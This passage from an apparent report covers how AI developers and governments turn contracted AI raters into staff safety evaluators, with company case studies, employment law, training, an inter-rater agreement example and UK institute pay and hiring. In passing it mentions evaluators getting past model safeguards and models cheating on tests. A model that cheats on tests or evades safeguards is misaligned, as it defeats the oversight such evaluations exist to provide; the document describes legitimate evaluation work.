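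Gurman (2024) writes in *Apple is moving an AI team from San Diego to Austin* that the contractors "ended up being fired and replaced with full-time employees". Apple brought the work in-house without making the contractors employees. It wanted direct control over who could hear the recordings, and it could get that without hiring the same people. Requiring customers to opt in probably did more for their privacy, because an employee listening to a private conversation is as intrusive as a contractor doing so.

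### What became of Apple's in-house team

By January 2024, this team had 121 people in San Diego working on Siri in languages including Hebrew, Arabic and several dialects of Spanish. Some had started reviewing the output of large language models. For each possible request to Siri, they chose the best of a handful of answers and explained their choice. Contractors do much the same task for other AI companies, and Apple had staff who could move to it when its technology changed.

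In 2024, Apple told its Siri evaluation team in San Diego to relocate to Austin, Texas, or lose their jobs. Most said they were unwilling to move, according to sources cited by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman. MacRumors' *Apple Relocating Siri Evaluation Team in San Diego to Austin* (2024) reports that Apple said everyone could continue in their role in Austin. Apple offered $7,000 towards the move. People who refused would get four weeks' severance pay, another week for each year they had worked, and six months of health insurance. They could apply for other jobs at Apple, but some doubted that they would qualify for many because they weren't engineers.

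An employee with four years' service would have left with eight weeks' pay, while the Cork contractor described getting a week's notice. The two groups worked in different countries, so local law may explain part of the gap. Employment still gave the San Diego team months of warning and a chance to stay. But it did little to help them build a career beyond reviewing, which would matter just as much to a rater hired by an AI developer.

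### xAI's tutors

xAI has hired many of the people who train its chatbot, Grok, as its own employees. It calls them AI tutors. They label and categorise data and give it context so that Grok can learn from it, which makes them closer to raters than to evaluators. Rivals typically leave this work to contractors from outside firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026).

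On 12 September 2025, xAI emailed at least 500 tutors to say that it was laying them off as it reduced its team of generalists. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* attributes the news to Business Insider and describes the team as the company's largest. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok* puts the team at 1,500 people, so about one in three lost their jobs. Those laid off immediately lost access to xAI's systems, but the company promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November.

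The next day, xAI announced that it would "immediately" expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. The post, reproduced in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), listed science, finance, medicine and safety among the fields for hiring. The cut therefore reflected a change in the kind of person xAI wanted, and was not evidence that it was giving the work to a vendor. It is unknown whether the company helped any generalists retrain as specialists, and learning a subject such as medicine takes years.

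xAI kept recruiting specialists for some time. In March 2026, it was looking for bankers, portfolio managers and credit analysts who could teach Grok about subjects such as distressed investing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). By early June, it had paused this hiring. A few days later it put an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet business in charge of the tutors. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) describes a team that includes "hundreds of experts". Since xAI's post gave no starting number, that can't confirm a tenfold increase.

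xAI is the only company in these cases with any public trace of a training programme for reviewers. SpaceXAI's *Onboarding & Training Specialist*, an advert under the company's newer name, seeks someone to take charge of each new tutor's preparation, from the job offer through orientation and initial training to later skill development. An advert shows what a company plans, and the tutors' actual training may be better or worse. But the role would make little sense if the company expected new experts to learn the work from written instructions alone.

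Direct employment didn't protect xAI's generalists. Their contracts had end dates, and the company could drop them almost as quickly as a developer can end a vendor's project. A contracted reviewer who is offered employment would do well to check whether the job is permanent.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplied Google with raters who edited, rewrote and tested answers from its Gemini chatbot and from AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that in 2023 Google began building a team of "super raters" that included teachers, writers and people with advanced degrees. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning.

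The workers and their employer gave different reasons for the dismissals. Andrew Lauzon, who had joined GlobalLogic in March 2024, told Wired that he received an email in mid-August and asked why he was being dismissed. He said the reason given was "ramp-down on the project", and added, "whatever that means" (quoted in HR Grapevine, 2025). Other workers said that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. At least two people filed complaints with the US National Labor Relations Board, alleging that they had lost their jobs for organising and speaking up.

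Automation is another possible explanation for the job losses. *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, Particle News' summary of Wired's reporting, says Wired saw internal documents that pointed to efforts to automate the rating process using the raters' own judgements. The documents do not prove that automation caused these job losses, and a project can wind down for ordinary reasons even while a company is trying to suppress a protest.

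There is no sign that Google hired the raters or gave their tasks to its own staff, so this case does not count as insourcing. It does show that experienced raters can count on little when they work for a vendor. Some had the education that evaluation teams look for and had spent more than a year judging Google's products, yet that experience gave them no route to a job at Google.

A survey of US data workers suggests that this is common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union and the research and advocacy group TechEquity, draws on 160 survey responses and 15 interviews. Workers often saw no opportunity to advance. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and 36% believed they were training AI to replace them. The exact percentages should be treated with caution because the sample is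 small and the union campaigns on the issue. Still, a developer that hires such workers as evaluators should not assume that a vendor has taught them the basics.

### Scale AI after Meta's investment

In June 2025, Meta took a large minority stake without voting rights in the data vendor Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on Meta's own AI research. Only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to go with him, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The two companies also planned to do more work together on data for AI models.

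A month later, Scale dismissed about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and ended the contracts of 500 contractors. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, blamed changes in demand. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Scale had also been losing customers since the deal. The two explanations are compatible, because Meta's rivals have good reason to stop sending their data to a company Meta partly owns, and Scale has less work to give out when they do.

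Scale also reportedly dismissed 12 contracted red-teamers after the investment. Their work was the closest to safety evaluation in these cases, but there is no sign that Meta or another developer hired them. Scale's workforce shrank within weeks of the deal, although a developer that buys into a vendor may expect to gain access to its workers.

### Has anyone converted safety evaluators?

No frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) is publicly known to have converted contracted safety evaluators into employees in 2025 or 2026. The closest case is xAI's call for safety specialists to work as tutors, but that was open recruitment, and tutors mainly produce training data.

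A few contracted evaluators have probably moved into staff jobs, but there is no basis for estimating how many, or how well they did afterwards. A contractor who applies for an advertised job and gets it looks like any other new employee, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent them from describing their earlier work. Microsoft's 3,000 conversions are on record largely because judges had to set the fees for the workers' lawyers. No AI developer has had to disclose in a similar dispute how many of its staff began as contractors.

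### Conversion or replacement

A developer that says it has brought reviewers in-house may have hired them as staff or replaced them, and its reported figures may not show which. Suppose a developer ends its contracts with 40 reviewers and hires 10 staff evaluators, six of them from the old group. It can truthfully say that 60% of its new team are former contractors, though it kept only 15% of the original reviewers.

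Microsoft's claim that over a third of its new employees had been temps doesn't show what share of its temps were hired. Comparing the 3,000 people it hired with the 8,000 to 12,000 who were due a settlement payment gives a better picture of how the workers fared, with a conversion rate of between 25% and 38%. This estimate is rough because some of those people had left Microsoft years earlier and may not have wanted to return.

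Microsoft and Apple probably differed largely because they made the change for different reasons. Microsoft's workers had a legal claim, which hiring other people would not have resolved. Apple was responding to complaints from customers, who had no reason to care whether it kept the same graders. A developer that insources to protect an unreleased model is in much the same position as Apple, since it can give only employees access to the model and recruit whomever it likes. A developer that mainly wants to keep its contractors' knowledge of its systems and tests would lose that knowledge by replacing them.

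Replacing contractors also takes time. Apple could stop grading for weeks while it recruited, because Siri kept running without the grading. An AI developer that needs test results before a release is less able to pause its testing. Even if it plans to replace its contractors, it has good reason to keep some of them until the new staff can run the tests without help.

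## How does a contracted reviewer become a staff evaluator?

Suppose a rater has spent a year scoring answers from a developer's model through a vendor, and the developer now wants to employ her as an evaluator. The developer has to check that the vendor's contract allows this, settle her legal status, test and vet her, and decide what she may see. She then has to learn the work under supervision before anyone relies on her conclusions.

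No developer appears to have published a procedure for making a contracted reviewer a staff evaluator. Vendors' terms, employment law and the UK AI Security Institute's testing methods are public, and a survey of US data workers covers the training raters get. Ordinary employment practice is the only guide to the order of the steps, the training exercises and the final sign-off.

### Does the vendor's contract allow it?

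A vendor loses income when a client hires its workers directly, so its contracts may restrict this. A September 2025 copy of Mercor's *Worker Terms of Service* bars workers from doing paid or unpaid work for any client Mercor introduces them to until two years after they leave Mercor. Mercor can waive the ban in writing. Workers have little room to negotiate, because Mercor's *Legal Support* page rules out changes to individual clauses of its standard agreements.

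Mercor tells contractors who ask about a full-time position that it is "unable to convert contracts into full-time employment". A developer could still ask Mercor for written consent to hire the contractor directly.

The ban's scope is unclear. Job postings usually leave out the developer's name, so a rater may not know which company she has promised to avoid. If she later answers that company's public advert, it is debatable whether Mercor introduced them. California, where Mercor is based, voids most contract terms that stop people from taking a job. A court there might refuse to enforce the ban, but few raters could afford to litigate.

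Some intermediaries instead charge a conversion fee to release the worker. Upwork, a general freelancing marketplace, lets clients pay one to hire its freelancers directly. ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service*, a summary of the company's terms, describes the fee as the alternative to keeping all transactions on the platform. There are no public figures for what AI vendors charge developers, if they charge anything.

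A developer that may want to hire a contracted reviewer should agree on the price of doing so when it first signs with the vendor. After a year, the reviewer knows the developer's tests well and would be costly to replace, which gives the vendor the kind of bargaining power Williamson described.

### Employee or contractor?

The legal tests of employment matter mostly for the time before the rater joins the payroll. If she was legally an employee during that time, someone may owe her wages or overtime. The same question arises if the developer trains her for a few months before offering her a job.

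The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) announces a final rule that will change the federal test of employee status for pay and overtime on 22 January 2027. Investigators will ask whether a worker is in business for herself or depends economically on an employer for work. The two most important factors are how much control each side has over the work and whether the worker can make a profit or loss through her own initiative or investment. Actual practice matters more than what the contract allows.

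Raters have some features of contractors and some of employees. Many choose their own hours and can work for competing companies, which suggests they are contractors. But a worker who can earn more only by working longer or faster looks like an employee, according to the National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026). Detailed instructions on how, when or where to work can also indicate employment, even if the company calls them quality standards.

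Training is a lesser factor in deciding whether a worker is a contractor or an employee, but it matters for a conversion. A worker who depends on the company to teach her the job looks more like an employee than one who brings specialised skills. A developer that spends three months teaching a freelancer to run its evaluations therefore strengthens the argument that it already employs her, so it would be safer to hire her before training her.

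Similarly, the staffing company HireArt argues in *How AI Companies Hire Trainers While Protecting Their IP* (2026) that it is legally and practically difficult to train freelancers the way companies train employees. It recommends having an agency employ them, a service HireArt sells.

A developer can still have legal duties when an agency employs the worker. As the Microsoft case showed, an agency and its client can both employ the same person. Each joint employer is liable for the worker's unpaid wages, and they must combine her hours when calculating overtime. The National Law Review's *DOL Proposes New Joint Employer Rule Under the FLSA, FMLA, and MSPA* (2026) sets out the four factors in a test that the Department of Labor proposed in April: who hires and fires the worker, who substantially controls her schedule or conditions, who sets her pay and who keeps her employment records. No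 single factor is decisive. If an agency worker trains beside the developer's evaluators on shifts their manager sets, the developer's control over her schedule points towards joint employment.

The new contractor rule binds the department's investigators but not the courts. It also doesn't change tax law, so the Internal Revenue Service, whose audit began Microsoft's dispute with its freelancers, will keep applying its own test.

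States can be stricter. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey use the ABC test, according to Mondaq's *DOL Suspends Enforcement Of Its March 2024 Independent Contractor Rule*. In its usual form, the test requires a company to show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. An AI developer would struggle to argue that judging AI answers is outside its usual business, though California exempts some occupations from the test.

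The UK's off-payroll working rules, often called IR35, are tax rules for contractors who work through an intermediary, usually their own company. A medium-sized or large client, or a public body of any size, must decide whether the contractor would count as an employee if hired directly. If so, whoever pays the contractor's company deducts income tax and National Insurance from the payment. That decision doesn't give the contractor holiday pay or other employment rights. The rules don't cover a freelance rater who works under her own name, but she may still be an employee under the ordinary legal tests.

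### Selection, vetting and access

A developer may learn little from a rater's work history about whether she can evaluate. Her non-disclosure agreement can prevent her from describing what she did. Mercor doesn't write employment verification letters, although its workers can download a letter confirming they took part in a project. The developer may have her past scores, but these mainly measure how well she followed its instructions.

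The developer would learn more from a work sample, a short version of the job itself. Psychologists have long considered work samples useful predictors of job performance, though in a 2022 reanalysis Paul Sackett and colleagues found them less accurate than earlier reviews had, and less accurate than structured interviews. That research concerned jobs in general, so applying it to AI evaluators is an inference.

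Mercor uses paid work trials, which it reviews within one to two weeks without giving direct feedback. It also has a "Rubrics Bootcamp" on marking guides, which most people finish in three to five hours.

An evaluator's work sample would need to be broader than a rater's. The developer could give the candidate a one-paragraph description of a threat, 20 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did during a test) and a table of results, with a mistake hidden in the test's set-up. The candidate would have half a day to write one page on what the evidence supports. A good rater might mark every transcript correctly but fail to notice that the model never had the tool it needed.

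Vetting can begin once the reviewer has passed. Mercor's background checks typically take one to two weeks, and government security clearance is a separate process. A developer should also ask about other jobs, since one could be for a competitor. In the survey of US data workers, 55% of respondents had at least one other job.

The AI Security Institute groups its staff by role. Each group has a named list of members, who see sensitive information only if they need it. The institute also gives each main AI company and each pre-release test its own code name, to keep the details from people outside the testing team.

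A developer could use similar groups to give a new evaluator access in stages. She might start with released models and old transcripts, then read transcripts from an unreleased model, and later run tests on a version with reduced safeguards. The institute doesn't describe this sequence, but it would limit the harm a new employee could do by accident or on purpose.

### What raters have been taught

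The best evidence on raters' training is a survey by the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and TechEquity. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), a CWA branch that helped produce the survey, announced it on 30 September.

The researchers collected their 160 survey responses and 15 interviews between April and July 2025. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and had been with their current employer for a median of one year. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, and some respondents were writers or worked on internet safety, so the percentages can't be applied to all US raters.

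Only 15% of respondents described their training as highly effective, while 49% called it moderately effective and 36% not effective. The study's headline figure is that 87% regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, but this seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". A more useful number is the 46% who said this happened several times a week or more. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described having a 97% accuracy target, almost no training, and written guidance that didn't cover the range of answers workers had to rate.

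About 26% of workers were not paid for training time, and 53% were not paid for the tests they took to qualify for work. Among independent contractors, 56% had unpaid training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. One WeLocalize rater said employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so that they don't have to pay for it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, also reports that training and meetings at the rating platform Outlier were mostly unpaid.

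Some workers got promoted, but most said it was unclear how to advance. One with a PhD was offered a promotion that brought more work without a matching rise in pay. Another had lost free access to online courses that full-time employees kept, and said contract workers got into trouble for studying in quiet periods. The same worker said non-disclosure agreements hurt people's résumés. Few of these workers would have had much chance to prepare for an evaluator's job, however able they were.

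Raters may also have learned habits that would make them worse evaluators. One former Outlier worker described having two hours to make a model fail, with no pay for anyone who didn't manage it. A tester in that position has a strong reason to count a doubtful failure as a real one, but an evaluator must be willing to report that an attack didn't work.

Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge. In late 2024, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A staff evaluator in the same position should say that she can't judge the answer. More than half of the surveyed workers who had target times said the times were often too short for accurate work. A developer that hires former raters may need to tell them plainly that they can slow down and leave a question open.

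### The skills gap

The AI Security Institute's guide to its own methods gives a good idea of what a rater would have to learn.

An evaluation begins with risk modelling, which means tracing how something a model can do could lead to harm. If the concern is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should read as though a novice wrote them, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations with novices. Some harmful acts are too dangerous to test directly, so evaluators choose a safer substitute and check with subject experts that it measures the right thing. They also have to test widely, because the institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, and a poor score in one area doesn't show that the model is harmless in the others.

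The evaluator then has to get the model's best performance. She rewords prompts and adds tools, and she may change the model's temperature, a setting that makes its answers more or less predictable. Sometimes she has to get past its safeguards to measure what it can do. In 2024, the institute said it was still far from being able to claim that its methods came close to what a determined attacker could achieve. A rater who has only judged finished answers may never have tried to get a better one from a model, although some contracted red-teamers have plenty of practice at this.

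Running a test environment is mostly engineering. The evaluator has to know what the model can reach, whether its tools work and how to stop a run. The break-ins of 2026 show how serious an error can be, but a beginner can practise safely on simple tasks with no internet access. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, lets her do this without seeing an unreleased model.

A score shows whether the model succeeded, and the transcript helps explain why. The evaluator reads the transcript to see whether the model lacked the ability, had a broken tool or found a way to cheat. Raters' experience is most useful here because they are used to reading closely and marking consistently.

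She also needs enough statistics to know when a difference between scores could be due to chance. If a model succeeds in three of ten independent attempts, its underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so a second model that succeeds in five of ten may be no better.

Finally, she has to write a conclusion that claims no more than the test can support. The institute drafts much of its report before it gets access to the model, including the background, methods, scoring rules and the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. It leaves the final prompts and settings open because they depend on the model. Drafting early gives research directors and outside advisers time to review the plan, and gives the evaluators less room to change their standard once they see the results.

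The institute's guide covers testing models but doesn't include a training course for staff, so the exercises in the table are inferences from ordinary workplace training.

| Skill | What a rater may bring | Suitable training |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a threat into a test | Subject knowledge, if she is an expert | Plan a test for a threat the team has already studied, then compare the two plans |
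| Getting the model's best performance | Practice at writing difficult prompts | Improve a weak result on a released model, then check it on new tasks |
| Running a test environment | Usually little | Set up a test in Inspect and find faults that a colleague has planted |
| Reading transcripts | Close reading and consistent marking | Mark old transcripts alone, then discuss disagreements with a senior evaluator |
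| Handling statistical uncertainty | Depends on her education | Reanalyse a finished evaluation and work out the likely range for each score |
| Writing a defensible conclusion | Practice at explaining ratings briefly | Write up old results without seeing the original report, then answer a reviewer's objections |

One person doesn't need to be equally good at all six skills. A physician who can design a realistic biology test can work with an engineer who runs the environment, but she needs to understand the engineer's part well enough to notice when a broken tool has made the model look safe. A developer that requires every skill in each new employee will probably reject many of the experts it most needs.

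### Measuring a trainee's judgement

Reading transcripts is probably the easiest of these skills to measure, because a trainee and a senior evaluator can mark the same transcripts without seeing each other's answers. For example, each could read the same 200 transcripts and flag those in which the model did something dangerous.

| | Senior flags | Senior clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |
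| Trainee clears | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The trainee and the senior agree on 170 of the 200 transcripts, or 85%, but a trainee who cleared every transcript without reading it would agree with the senior on 160, or 80%.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. The trainee flags 25% of the transcripts and the senior flags 20%. If each flagged transcripts at random at those rates, both would flag 5% of them (0.25 × 0.20) and both would clear 60% (0.75 × 0.80). They would therefore agree 65% of the time by chance. Kappa is their actual agreement beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

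κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the trainee who read nothing would score. On a common scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.57 counts as "moderate", although they acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary.

A developer should care more about which mistakes the trainee makes. She missed 10 of the 40 transcripts that the senior flagged, or 25%. Her 20 extra flags took someone time to check, but a missed transcript could leave a dangerous ability undetected. Kappa counts both kinds of error equally. If the trainee alone had flagged 10 and the senior alone 20, kappa would still be 0.57, but the trainee would have missed 20 of 50, or 40%.

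Kappa also depends on how common the flagged behaviour is. Suppose the two disagree on the same 30 transcripts, but both flag only three and clear 167. They still agree 85% of the time, but kappa falls to about 0.09. A team therefore shouldn't compare a trainee's kappa on a set full of dangerous examples with someone else's on ordinary runs.

With only forty flagged transcripts, the trainee's underlying miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, so the senior would need to give her more of them to estimate the rate precisely.

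The senior evaluator may also be wrong. A third evaluator should read the 30 disputed transcripts without knowing who flagged them. If she agrees with most of the trainee's extra flags, the senior evaluator has been missing dangerous behaviour.

The AI Security Institute's guide describes a similar check on automated graders but not on trainees, so this use of kappa comes from other fields where people have to make consistent judgements.

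### Supervised work and sign-off

After these exercises, the new evaluator can take on a small part of a live evaluation. She might read one group of transcripts while a senior evaluator independently reads a sample of them. If they agree on the serious cases, the senior evaluator can check fewer of her transcripts next time. If not, they need to find out whether she misunderstood the threat, the test or the instructions.

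It would be sensible to do most of the teaching before a new model arrives. When an outside team has only four or five days with a model, its senior staff can't spend much of it explaining methods. Because the institute designs tests in advance, trainees have time to draft a plan, have it criticised and correct it. A developer's own team may have longer with the model, but release deadlines put it under similar pressure.

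Sign-off means a senior evaluator accepts responsibility for letting the trainee do a task without routine checking. It should cover particular tasks, since someone who reads transcripts well may not be ready to run a model with reduced safeguards. For transcript reading, the developer could set a maximum miss rate in advance. For running tests, it could require the trainee to find a planted fault and stop a practice run correctly. Written conclusions need a reviewer to question them, and even experienced evaluators should have a reviewer before a major release.

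The approval also needs a review date. An evaluator who learned on one generation of models could apply outdated judgements to the next, as the institute did over internet access. She should therefore repeat at least the transcript test when a new model behaves differently.

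## How do governments recruit and keep evaluators?

Governments also have to train and supervise evaluators, but they pay less than AI developers and have stricter hiring rules. The UK has built a large in-house team. The US has a small centre that has borrowed experts from other agencies, and the European Commission combines fixed-term staff with contractors and a panel of scientists.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
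|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Around 250, over 100 of them technical | No recent public count | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
| Annual budget | £66 million, before new money announced in October 2026 | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Technical pay | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | Federal pay scales, with a ceiling | EU pay scales, by grade and experience |
| Quicker hiring | "Class approvals" | Exceptions open to federal agencies generally | Fixed-term contracts |
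| Outside help | Secondees, consultants, research grants | Scale AI agreement, other agencies' specialists | Tendered contracts, scientific panel |
| Turnover | No published rate; several leaders have changed | Two directors gone in 2026 | No published rate |

These headcounts include many people who don't evaluate models. The UK total comes from a spring 2026 official job advert, AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, and includes recruiters, finance staff and policy advisers. UK AISI separately reports more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the institute's staff at roughly 100, probably counting only technical staff. The EU figure comes from the Commission's own description of its office and includes lawyers and economists.

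### How the UK built its team

The UK institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. In January 2024, it advertised for people to build and lead teams on hacking, safeguards and loss of control, meaning the risk that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. It also sought research scientists, software engineers, interface designers and a chief information security officer. UK AISI's website listed over 30 technical staff in an early, undated count, and that team has more than tripled since then.

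The institute has a specialist recruitment team that approaches researchers at AI companies, engineers at start-ups and others who would not normally consider a government job. It can offer them access to unreleased models from several developers, which no single developer can do. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads its red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

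### What the institute pays

Technical staff get a base salary and a technical allowance, which they can spend as they like. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for researchers interested in controlling AI agents, lists five levels. The last column of the table applies the institute's pension rate of 28.97% to the base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
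|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | About £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | About £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | About £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | About £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | About £21,600 |

The allowance lets the institute nearly double a civil servant's pay, but it adds nothing to the pension. If the pension rate applied to the whole Level 7 salary, the institute would contribute about £42,000 a year, almost twice what it does now.

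The maximum advertised salary at Level 7 stayed at £145,000 between April 2025 and August 2026. An earlier advert, reposted on the job site Jobijoba, split it into a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. By August 2026, the base had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount. On the advertised scale, someone earning the maximum gained about £1,700 in pension contributions.

The New York Times converts £145,000 to about $195,000. The highest salary advertised by METR, a nonprofit, is about 2.6 times that. Many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some of them call a government "tour of duty". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his Anthropic shares after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. Few evaluators have had an investment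 like his, but people who leave a developer may face the same choice with a smaller shareholding in it.

Only technical staff get the higher pay. The deputy director who runs recruitment, finance and security starts at £81,000, less than a Level 4 researcher. The AI Security Institute also seems to regard pay as a continuing problem, because it has advertised for someone to work on it. The advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, lists experience of staff retention and familiarity with civil-service pay constraints as desirable.

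### How class approvals speed up hiring

The civil service must normally appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates these appointments, make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it made exceptions for the institute.

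In 2024, the institute told the Commission it had a problem because the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying. The institute's parent department argued that the team was urgently needed and required skills unavailable elsewhere in government.

The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which gave the institute permission in advance to hire a small number of people, so it did not have to make a separate case for each. The approvals covered only certain types of role, and the institute's assessment of candidates had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the appointments, then allowed more of them as the institute's reporting improved. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

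This is good evidence that a government can loosen its hiring rules without abandoning them, although the Commission is describing its own success. The Commission doesn't say how many people the institute hired this way, how long each appointment took or how many of them stayed. Hiring someone in one week would still be difficult because, according to UK AISI, technical candidates submit a CV and a short statement, do one or two skills assessments and then have two to four interviews.

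Quick hiring could also make it harder to keep people. The Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so an evaluator hired through one may have to win an open competition to stay. Exceptions also carry some risk of favouritism, because the field is small enough that candidates and interviewers often know each other. The Commission publishes exceptions only for directors (Pay Band 2) and above, so outsiders cannot easily see how the institute chose most of its evaluators.

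### Clearance, standardised panels and promotion

The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but they can't all get the same security clearance. Everyone it appoints needs a criminal record check and basic security vetting. For some technical roles, the institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a Counter Terrorist Check. That check and the higher Security Check usually require at least two years of recent UK residence. Developed Vetting, for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten years.

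Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, says these rules can stop experts without a long history in the UK from sharing what they know in classified settings. An American who moves to London for the job could start testing models long before she could discuss some of the results with intelligence officials. This weakens one of the main arguments for government testing, which is that governments have access to national security information.

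Requiring security clearance for a short appointment can rule out nearly everyone outside government. When the institute needed someone to cover its deputy director's parental leave, it considered only people who already held a Security Check. This was understandable, because anyone else might have spent much of the leave waiting for vetting, but it excluded most of the people who run recruitment at technology companies.

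In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich also criticises name-blind recruitment and standardised panels. Name-blind recruitment hides a candidate's identity to reduce bias, but much of the evidence of an AI researcher's ability is published under their name, so it could also hide their best work. Standardised panels assess everyone in the same way, so they may have little room to follow up an unusual answer about how a model cheated on a test. The institute has relaxed this a little by not making candidates follow the civil service's usual formula for interview answers, which is to describe a situation, their task, what they did and the result.

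These practices protect candidates whom interviewers might otherwise overlook, including raters without a well-known employer on their CV. A practical work sample would keep much of that protection, because the institute can judge candidates' technical skill from answers with the names removed.

Wallich says rigid promotion structures also frustrate staff. The pay scale suggests one reason. A Level 4 evaluator can earn at most £95,000 and a Level 5 evaluator at least £105,000, with no salaries advertised in between, so an evaluator who gets better at the job without moving up a level will soon reach a pay limit. Wallich has moved to the Constellation Institute, a US nonprofit that works on AI safety.

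### Secondees and departures

Secondments avoid some of these problems. A secondee's home organisation usually keeps paying her, so the institute doesn't have to fit her salary into its own scale. The institute also uses consulting contracts, but it doesn't say how many of its staff are on either arrangement.

The disadvantage of a secondment is that the home organisation can take the person back. In 2025, the institute appointed Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that he replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, who had been promoted within the institute's parent department. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. Neither the institute nor the press called this a secondment, but it had much the same effect, because the institute had to find a new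 leader after about a year.

His successor is Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who helped set up the institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) notes that the government has also scrapped the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's original parent. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that the institute's chief technology officer would step back from full-time work at the end of the month for personal reasons but remain vice-chair. The institute's careers page also calls Geoffrey Irving its former chief scientist. On 12 October, the institute was inviting interest in the research director job.

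So many changes in little more than a year could disrupt the institute's work, but they are weak evidence about whether ordinary evaluators stay. The institute probably knows whether they do. AI Security Institute's *People Data Lead* describes a job that includes tracking joiners, leavers and vacancies, but the results are for internal use. If the institute had 100 technical staff and each stayed for two years, it would have to replace about 50 a year to remain the same size.

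AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government will invest a further £120 million in the institute, without saying over how many years. As part of the same package, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets aside £165 million for a national initiative on AI and biosecurity, including a new laboratory. This could make recruitment harder for the institute, because the laboratory will also need biologists who understand AI.

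### The US centre

The Biden administration founded the US centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

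CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The top salary on the main federal pay scale was about $195,000 in 2025, almost the same as the UK institute's maximum. At that salary, CAISSI's entire budget would pay about 50 people, with nothing left for benefits or computing.

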